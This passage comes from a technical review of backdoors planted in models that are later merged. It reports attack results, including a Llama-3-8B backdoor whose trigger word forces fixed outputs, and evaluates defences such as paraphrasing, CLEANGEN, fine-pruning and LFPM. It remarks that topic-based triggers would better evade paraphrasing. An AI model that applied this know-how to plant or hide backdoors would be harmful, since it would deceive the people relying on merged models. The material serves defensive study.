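| DELLA | 99.8 | 1.2 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| Task arithmetic, ViT-L/14 | 85.0 | 0.9 | 65.0 | 61.9 |
| Task arithmetic, two malicious suppliers | 91.9 | 5.3 | 69.0 | 67.7 |

In the last row, one supplier targeted Cars196 and the other CIFAR-10. The average ASR of 5.3% comes from 0.7% on Cars196 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. A clean CIFAR-10 model had an ASR of 10.6% with the same trigger, so the 9.8% is not evidence that a backdoor survived. Because the suppliers attacked different tasks, this test provides little evidence about suppliers who reinforce one another's backdoors.

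A merging party would have trouble choosing α because it does not know which attack the merged model contains, if any. Zhu's group used 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM. The party could raise α as long as accuracy on every task stays acceptable. In the experiments, the ASR fell quickly as α increased, so even a fairly low value might help.

LFPM took about 19 minutes and a peak of 10.9 GB of graphics memory. PAM took 14 minutes, SAM 18 and SAU 22. LFPM's running time and memory use do not depend on how many models were merged, because it works only on the merged model. IBVS took 3.7 hours because the merging party has to train both a clean and a backdoored model, but that party could reuse the backdoor vector for later merges from the same base model.

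The group that developed LFPM produced all the figures for it, including those for the adaptive attack, so they should be considered provisional until another group reproduces them. An attacker with no stake in LFPM might find a more effective way to evade it. The experiments also cover only CLIP image classifiers.

### Defences for merged language models

The most relevant tests for language models are in *Merge Hijacking*, where Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor to survive merging and then tried three existing defences against it. They merged three Llama-3-8B models, which judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether a tweet contains hate speech. In the main version of the attack, a rare trigger word makes the merged model reply with a fixed word whatever the task. In another version, it makes the model give the wrong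 label.

Yuan's group also tried BadMerging and LoBAM on Llama-3-8B. BadMerging had an ASR of zero even before merging, and LoBAM survived merging only at a strength that made the supplied model useless on its own task. Results for these two attacks on image models therefore don't carry over to language models, and neither do results for repairs tested against them.

The table gives the averages over the three tasks, in per cent.

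| Attacker's output | Defence | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | None | 100 | 81.3 |
| Fixed word | Paraphrasing | 40.9 | 80.0 |
| Fixed word | CLEANGEN | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fixed word | Fine-tuning | 100 | 81.1 |
| Fixed word | Fine-tuning and pruning | 100 | 80.8 |
| Wrong label | None | 96.0 | 81.0 |
| Wrong label | CLEANGEN | 71.3 | 65.9 |

Paraphrasing uses a second language model, here GPT-3.5-turbo, to reword every input, and leaves the merged model unchanged. This removed the trigger more than half the time and reduced accuracy only slightly. But it adds a call to another model for every request, and an attacker would still succeed on two attempts in five. A rare-word trigger is also relatively easy to remove, because the input can be reworded without it. A trigger based on the input's topic would be more likely to survive.

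CLEANGEN compares the merged model's tokens with a reference model's choices as the merged model generates its output, and replaces suspicious tokens with the reference model's own. It blocked the fixed word completely, but accuracy on the question task fell from 85% to 59%, where guessing would score about 50%. This is probably because the reference model had been trained to sort news articles, so its replacements were poor answers for the other tasks. A reference model trained on all the tasks should do less damage, but a merging party that had such a model and could trust it would hardly need the merge.

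CLEANGEN looks much less effective when the attacker wants a wrong label, with an ASR of 71%. Part of that figure probably comes from ordinary mistakes, because each task has only two labels and every error on a triggered input therefore gives the attacker's label. CLEANGEN raised the error rate on clean inputs to 34%. Subtracting the clean error rate from the ASR leaves about 37 points with CLEANGEN and 77 without it. By this measure, the defence removed about half of the backdoor's effect but also greatly reduced accuracy.

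Fine-pruning is the only one of the three methods that repairs the weights. Yuan's group fine-tuned the merged model on 100 clean examples from each task and then pruned a fifth of the weights in every layer. The attack success rate (ASR) remained at 100% on all three tasks after both steps. Accuracy changed so little that whoever merged the models would have had no sign that the repair had failed.

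Pruning did work in Chen's experiments, but it was done before the merge and the backdoor was not designed to withstand it. Yuan's group attributes the failure of pruning after the merge to how it made its backdoor robust. Pruning Yuan's malicious model before the merge would show whether the timing or the backdoor's design made the difference.

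## What the precautions cost in accuracy, data and usable models

Precautions have drawbacks for the merging party whether or not any model has a backdoor. Rejecting an honest supplier's model removes a skill from the merge, and repairing the merged model can damage skills that worked properly.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a repository holds 1,000 adapters, 1% of which have backdoors, and a detector catches 95% of the backdoored adapters but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. All three percentages are illustrative. The table shows the average result.

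| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 59 adapters, of which about 10 have backdoors and 49 are clean. A flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 16%, and a pass lowers it to 0.05%. These results depend heavily on how common backdoors are. If one adapter in ten had a backdoor, 68% of the flags would be correct, compared with 2% if one in 1,000 did.

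False alarms also accumulate within a merge. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten clean models (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Bringing that chance below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 200. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 600 clean test adapters with no false alarms, but Puertolas Merenciano's group tested only 50 for each base model.

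A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag 9 of the 9.5 backdoored adapters and 2.5 of the 49.5 clean ones that the first one flagged, so 78% of the adapters that failed both tests would have backdoors. But two detectors that both respond to unusual training data would tend to flag the same honest suppliers. Combining different kinds of tests, such as Lelle's weight statistic and candidate triggers, is better.

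### What a wrongful rejection removes

Rejecting a model lowers the merged model's accuracy on its task by less than the rejected model's own accuracy suggests, because the base model can already do part of the task. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's ViT-B/32 without fine-tuning had an accuracy of 45.5% on EuroSAT and 32.3% on GTSRB, a dataset of road signs.

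Zhu and colleagues used the same base model in their merge with a BadMerging backdoor. The separate EuroSAT and road-sign models scored 97.8% and 94.3% on their tasks, but the merged model scored only 62.2% and 43.1%. Leaving out the EuroSAT model would lower accuracy on EuroSAT by about 17 points, and leaving out the road-sign model would lower accuracy on road signs by about 11. Wrongly rejecting a model loses more accuracy when the merging method preserves skills better. In Yang and colleagues' merge with Concrete AM, EuroSAT accuracy was 90.2%, so wrongly rejecting the EuroSAT model would lower it by about 45 points.

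These estimates are rough because they compare figures from different papers, whose tests may have used different pictures or class descriptions. On Cars, Jang's fine-tuned model scored 99.5% and Yang's 78.1%, which suggests their tests differed. Leaving out a model can also improve accuracy on the other tasks by reducing interference. The merging party can measure both effects with a leave-one-out merge.

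### A rule for rejecting, repairing or accepting

Let V be the value that a contributed model's skill adds to the merge, p the probability that the model has a backdoor, and H the expected harm if it does. V and H have to be in the same unit, such as money. Accepting the model is worth

V − pH

and rejecting it is worth 0. The merging party should therefore accept the model if p is less than V/H. If the skill is worth 100 and a backdoor would do 2,000 of harm, the limit is 5%. A model that passed the detector above is well below this limit, and a flagged one is well above it.

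The rule changes when a second supplier offers an equally good model that has passed the screen. Let c be the cost of finding, licensing and screening the replacement, and p₂ the probability that it has a backdoor. Replacing the first model is worth

V − c − p₂H

so the merging party should keep the first model only if (p − p₂)H is less than c. The value of the skill no longer matters, because the merge gets it either way. If c is 10, the limit on p falls from 5% to about 0.55%. An unscreened model with a 1% chance of a backdoor would be acceptable as the only source of a skill, but not when a screened replacement is this cheap.

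Repairing the merged model is worth

V − L − rpH

where L is the cost of the repair, including the accuracy lost on all tasks, and r is the share of the harm that remains. The table uses an L of 30 and an r of 0.1, which are made up like the other values.

| Choice | Flagged (p = 16%) | Unscreened (p = 1%) | Passed (p = 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −222 | 80 | 99 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
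| Repair | 38 | 68 | 70 |
| Replace with a screened model | 89 | 89 | 89 |

Repairing a flagged model that has no replacement looks better than rejecting it, but only if no more than about 22% of the harm remains after the repair. The merging party cannot measure this remaining fraction, r, without the trigger. In one of Zhu's merges, IBVS raised the attack success rate, which corresponds to an r above 1.

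A repair acts on the whole merge, so the merging party incurs L once and reduces the risk from all suppliers. Ten unscreened models would have an expected harm of 200, and a repair with an L of 30 would prevent 180 of it. Ten models that passed the screen would have an expected harm of about 11, which is too little to justify the repair.

The inputs to the rule are uncertain, and p may be the most misleading. If the detector cannot recognise the attack, as seems to be the case with Neural Cleanse and BadMerging, a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of a backdoor. Even at p = 0.05%, the merging party should reject a model that passes the screen if the harm, H, is more than about 1,900 times the value of the skill.

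H should include only the harm that this model adds, because counting harm from a weakness in the base model would overstate the benefit of rejection.

### Losses that the average hides

A single number for lost accuracy can hide the failure of a whole task. The table shows the percentage accuracy in Zhu's merge with BadMerging, before and after three repairs. SUN397 is a dataset of scenes, and Pets is a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

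| Task | No repair | LFPM | SAU | IBVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 53.9 | 36.9 |
| Cars196 | 58.1 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 44.8 |
| SUN397 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 60.6 | 56.4 |
| EuroSAT | 62.2 | 45.7 | 15.4 | 22.5 |
| GTSRB | 43.1 | 33.3 | 27.6 | 16.7 |
| Pets | 85.4 | 85.1 | 80.5 | 79.9 |
| Average | 63.6 | 58.7 | 47.0 | 42.9 |

LFPM lowered average accuracy by five points. EuroSAT lost 16.5 points and GTSRB lost 9.8, together 88% of all the lost points, while three of the other tasks hardly changed. After the repair, accuracy on EuroSAT and GTSRB was about the same as Jang's figures for the base model without fine-tuning. If the two papers' tests are comparable, LFPM removed nearly everything the merge had gained on these two tasks, and leaving out both honest suppliers would have lowered accuracy about as much. SAU and IBVS left accuracy on both tasks below the base model's.

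Accuracy on EuroSAT and GTSRB also fell the most when Zhu's group used LFPM against LoBAM and against the adaptive attack. The repair data may be the reason. LFPM's final blend halves the suppliers' changes in the BadMerging test, and its counteracting model was trained on ImageNet, mostly photographs of everyday objects and animals. That training can make up for the lost changes on similar pictures, but it includes little that resembles EuroSAT's satellite images or GTSRB's road signs. Adding labelled pictures from those two tasks to the repair data might reduce the loss.

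DAM loses less accuracy, but its losses are also uneven across tasks. With two backdoored models, its average accuracy was 0.7 points below that of Concrete AM. Accuracy on Cars fell from 75.0% to 69.3%, while MNIST, RESISC45 and EuroSAT improved slightly. The Cars model was clean, so the largest loss was on an honest supplier's task. With four backdoored models, Cars improved by 0.6 points and EuroSAT lost the most, 2.8 points. The merging party therefore cannot assume that the tasks that lost accuracy in a published experiment will also lose it in its own merge.

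It is safer to set a minimum accuracy for each task before choosing a repair. If the limit is a five-point loss on any task, LFPM exceeds it in Zhu's BadMerging merge. DAM exceeds it with two backdoored models but not with four. The minimum can differ between tasks, since a five-point loss on road signs may matter more than the same loss on pet breeds.

### What each method requires

The methods also differ in the data and training they require, which often determines whether a merging party can use them. In the table, "reject" means the method helps decide whether to keep a model, and "edit" means it changes the weights that go into the final model. The table omits attack success rates because comparing them would be misleading when the experiments used different attacks, merges and clean baselines.

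| Method | Data or models needed | Labels needed | Training needed | Rejects or edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight detectors for adapters | 100 to 500 clean and backdoored adapters for the same base model | Which adapters have backdoors | Adapters and a classifier | Reject |
| Neural Cleanse | A small set of clean pictures | To leave out pictures of the class under test | No, but one search per class | Reject |
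| MM-BD | None | No | No, but one search per class | Reject |
| Candidate triggers | Task inputs, a list of phrases and clean adapters | Correct answers | Only the clean adapters | Reject |
| BAIT | Several harmless prompts | No | No | Reject |
| Scale-Up | The inputs that users send | No | No | Reject single inputs |
| Same-task averaging | About five more models per task | No | No | Edit |
| Module switching | Another model for the task and 20 to 50 examples per class | Yes | No, but a search | Edit |
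| Guided module substitution | Another model for a similar task and part of the training data | Yes | No, but a search | Edit |
| DAM | Inputs from every task | No | Masks and coefficients | Edit |
| IBVS | Any suitable dataset | Yes | Two fine-tuned models | Edit |
| LFPM | Pictures from any suitable dataset (10,000 in the tests) | Yes | A prompt and an extra model | Edit |
| ANP, AWM and SAU | Task inputs | Yes | Yes, after merging | Edit |

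ANP and AWM are older repairs that prune or mask the parts of a network that react strongly to small disturbances.

Merging itself has some of the same requirements. For example, Yang and colleagues list task arithmetic and TIES as requiring labelled validation data, and DAM needs no data beyond what adaptive merging already uses.

Labelled data and extra training do not guarantee better protection. Yang and colleagues applied the repair methods ANP, AWM and SAU to a merge that included two backdoored models. The attack success rate on the attacked tasks stayed at about 73%, the same as with AdaMerging without repair. They suggest that these methods depend on high-quality labelled data, which is often unavailable in merging.

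The requirements can also exclude honest suppliers more often than false alarms do, for example when no detector exists for a supplier's base model or no other supplier offers the same skill.

### When a trigger is proof of ownership

Some honest owners deliberately train a trigger into their models as an ownership fingerprint, a secret input that produces an unusual response. An owner who suspects that someone has copied the model can send the secret input to the suspected copy and check the response. This works even when the suspected copy is available only through an online service.

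*MERGEPRINT* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) describes a fingerprint designed to survive merging. In its example, a long string of mostly meaningless characters makes a fingerprinted mathematics model answer "transformer", while unrelated models answer something else. The fingerprint still worked when the owner's model made up only 10% of the merge. It also survived most merges with up to six other models in equal shares, though with the TIES merging method it disappeared when the sixth was added. Two owners' fingerprints could both work in the same merged model.

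A fingerprint meets the definition of a backdoor except for the owner's intent, and Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that backdoor attacks use similar techniques. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method, Instructional Fingerprint, as a poisoning attack that the owner carries out on its own model. The owner fine-tunes the model until it memorises secret inputs and the response they should trigger.

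The effects of screening on fingerprints described here are inferred from how the methods work, not from tests. Detectors that respond to unusual training data could flag a fingerprinted model, because the owner used such data. Instructional Fingerprint seems more likely to be flagged than MergePrint, since some scanners for language models look for memorised text. MergePrint's input has 174 characters, and more than 80% of them must be correct, so trying a list of likely triggers is very unlikely to set it off. Its response can be a single word, which leaves BAIT little text to reconstruct. Keeping the fingerprint secret protects the owner, but it also makes the fingerprint resemble a well-hidden backdoor.

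Whether a repair erases a fingerprint probably depends on the repair. Yamabe's group found that MergePrint survived quantisation, fine-tuning on general instructions, and pruning of up to half the weights, so it would probably survive light fine-tuning and pruning like that in Yuan's experiments. It would probably also survive averaging six models, because each would still make up 17% of the merged model. Paraphrasing every input should block it, since rewording would change far more than a fifth of the characters. A repair that can remove a backdoor built to survive merging might also remove the fingerprint, leaving the owner without its evidence.

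Other fingerprints are less durable, so an owner can lose this evidence even if no one repairs the model. Cong and colleagues merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 chat model with a mathematics model, and Instructional Fingerprint still worked more than half the time in the merges that kept both skills. Yamabe and colleagues put the fingerprint in the mathematics model, and it nearly disappeared when that model made up 50% or less of the merge. A missing fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that whoever merged the models removed it on purpose.

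Cong's group also tested a watermark that appears when a model runs at full precision and disappears when someone quantises it. The watermark broke in merges that kept both skills. If the merging party looks for dormant backdoors by comparing each contributed model before and after quantisation, such a watermark could cause a difference unrelated to any attack. This too is an inference, but the merging party can check it by asking the owner whether the model has a watermark.

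### When an authorised model cannot be merged

Researchers have also proposed methods, such as PaRaMS and MergeLock, that change a model's weights so that it gives the same answers by itself but ruins any merge. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, giving 6 times the input. Its owner can change the two weights to 20 and 0.3 without changing the result. But averaging these weights with the 2 and 3 of an unaltered copy gives 11 and 1.65, so the merged model multiplies its input by about 18.

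Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both protections on eight CLIP models in *Model Unmerging*. Without protection, merges of the SUN397 model with one other model had an average accuracy of 78.1%. Protecting the SUN397 model reduced this to 5.9% with PaRaMS and 3.8% with MergeLock. The other model in each pair was unprotected, so protecting one supplier's model also destroyed the skill that another supplier's model brought to the merge.

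Protected weights can look highly anomalous. In the ordinary SUN397 model, the attention query and key matrices were an average distance of 0.3 from the base model, compared with 20.1 with PaRaMS and 270.3 with MergeLock. A limit on the norm of the task vector would probably reject both protected models, and comparing their task vectors with others would mostly measure the protection. Tests based only on the model's answers should give the same results as before, because the protection doesn't change those answers. Wang and colleagues measured the distances and the accuracy, but the consequences for screening are inferences.

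MergeGuard, introduced in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), slightly changes the model's answers. It spreads the task's information over more weights during fine-tuning and then subtracts part of the task vector. The protected model loses less than 1.5% of its accuracy, but after merging, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.2% on GTSRB and from 96.0% to 11.4% on MNIST, both with ViT-L/14. Spreading out the changes could also affect statistics such as kurtosis, so a detector fitted to ordinary models might misjudge a protected one.

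MergeGuard does not cover LoRA adapters, and MergeLock does not work on them. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock to adapters, the adapters' average accuracy fell from 88% to about 6% or less, even without a merge. They therefore developed TRAP², which builds the protection into the adapter during training. The protected adapter works at full strength but fails when someone scales it up or down, as most merging methods do. Unmerged, it averaged 88.1% accuracy, the same as an ordinary adapter.

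Anyone merging adapters could check for this kind of protection by running each adapter alone at several strengths. As the strength increases, an ordinary adapter's accuracy should usually move gradually from the base model's level towards its full-strength level. If accuracy instead falls well below the base model's level at half strength, the adapter is unsuitable for an ordinary merge. The test needs labelled inputs but no trigger. It cannot distinguish an owner's protection from sabotage, because both would cause the same drop.

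Permission to merge a protected model helps little unless the owner also provides a usable copy. With MergeLock, the owner can share a secret key that restores the original weights. For MergeGuard and TRAP², the simplest solution is for the owner to share an unprotected copy. PaRaMS is easier to undo, since Wang's group recovered an average accuracy of 77.8% by realigning the weights without any data. An authorised party should still ask before removing a protection, because permission to merge may not cover it.

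The merging party should screen the unprotected copy it will merge, since results for the protected weights may not apply to it. If the owner used MergeLock, the merging party can also run both copies on the same inputs. Their answers should match apart from rounding errors, and a larger difference suggests that the owner supplied a different model. MergeGuard changes the answers slightly, so this comparison would be less conclusive. In either case, the owner should sign the unprotected copy separately.

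### Disclosing fingerprints to authorised users

An owner could avoid some false alarms by telling authorised users the input and response that make up its fingerprint. Yamabe and colleagues require this pair to remain confidential, because anyone who knows the input can block it or train the response away, so the owner could share it under a confidentiality agreement, as with a MergeLock key.

Disclosure would also give the merging party a known trigger for testing a repair. If the model responds to it just as it did before the repair, the repair has failed to remove at least one trained trigger. Even if the response has disappeared, a malicious backdoor may remain, because repairs don't affect all triggers equally. That version would also have lost the owner's fingerprint, so it is best to run the test on a separate copy and agree beforehand on what the final model should keep.

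A malicious supplier could describe its backdoor as a fingerprint. The merging party should therefore test the declared secret input in different situations, including alongside a harmful request or an input from another supplier's task. The fingerprint should produce only the response that the owner declared, and any other change in behaviour needs a separate explanation. The declaration should not excuse a second trigger.

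Owners who don't want to reveal everything could embed several fingerprints and disclose one. Yamabe's group found that most fingerprints continued to work when a model contained more than one, but the undisclosed ones could still cause false alarms. The owner could also publish a hash of each pair, combined with a long random string, when it releases the model. If a scanner later finds a suspicious response, the owner can reveal the matching pair and string, and the hash will show that the owner had committed to that pair at release.

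Some fingerprints avoid the conflict because they do not train a trigger into the model. Yamabe and colleagues describe methods that compare a suspected copy's weights or internal activity with those of the owner's model. These methods require access to the suspected copy, which a thief would refuse but an authorised merging party could agree to give. An owner with such an agreement could supply authorised users with a copy that has no trained fingerprint, and any trigger they found in it would then need an explanation.
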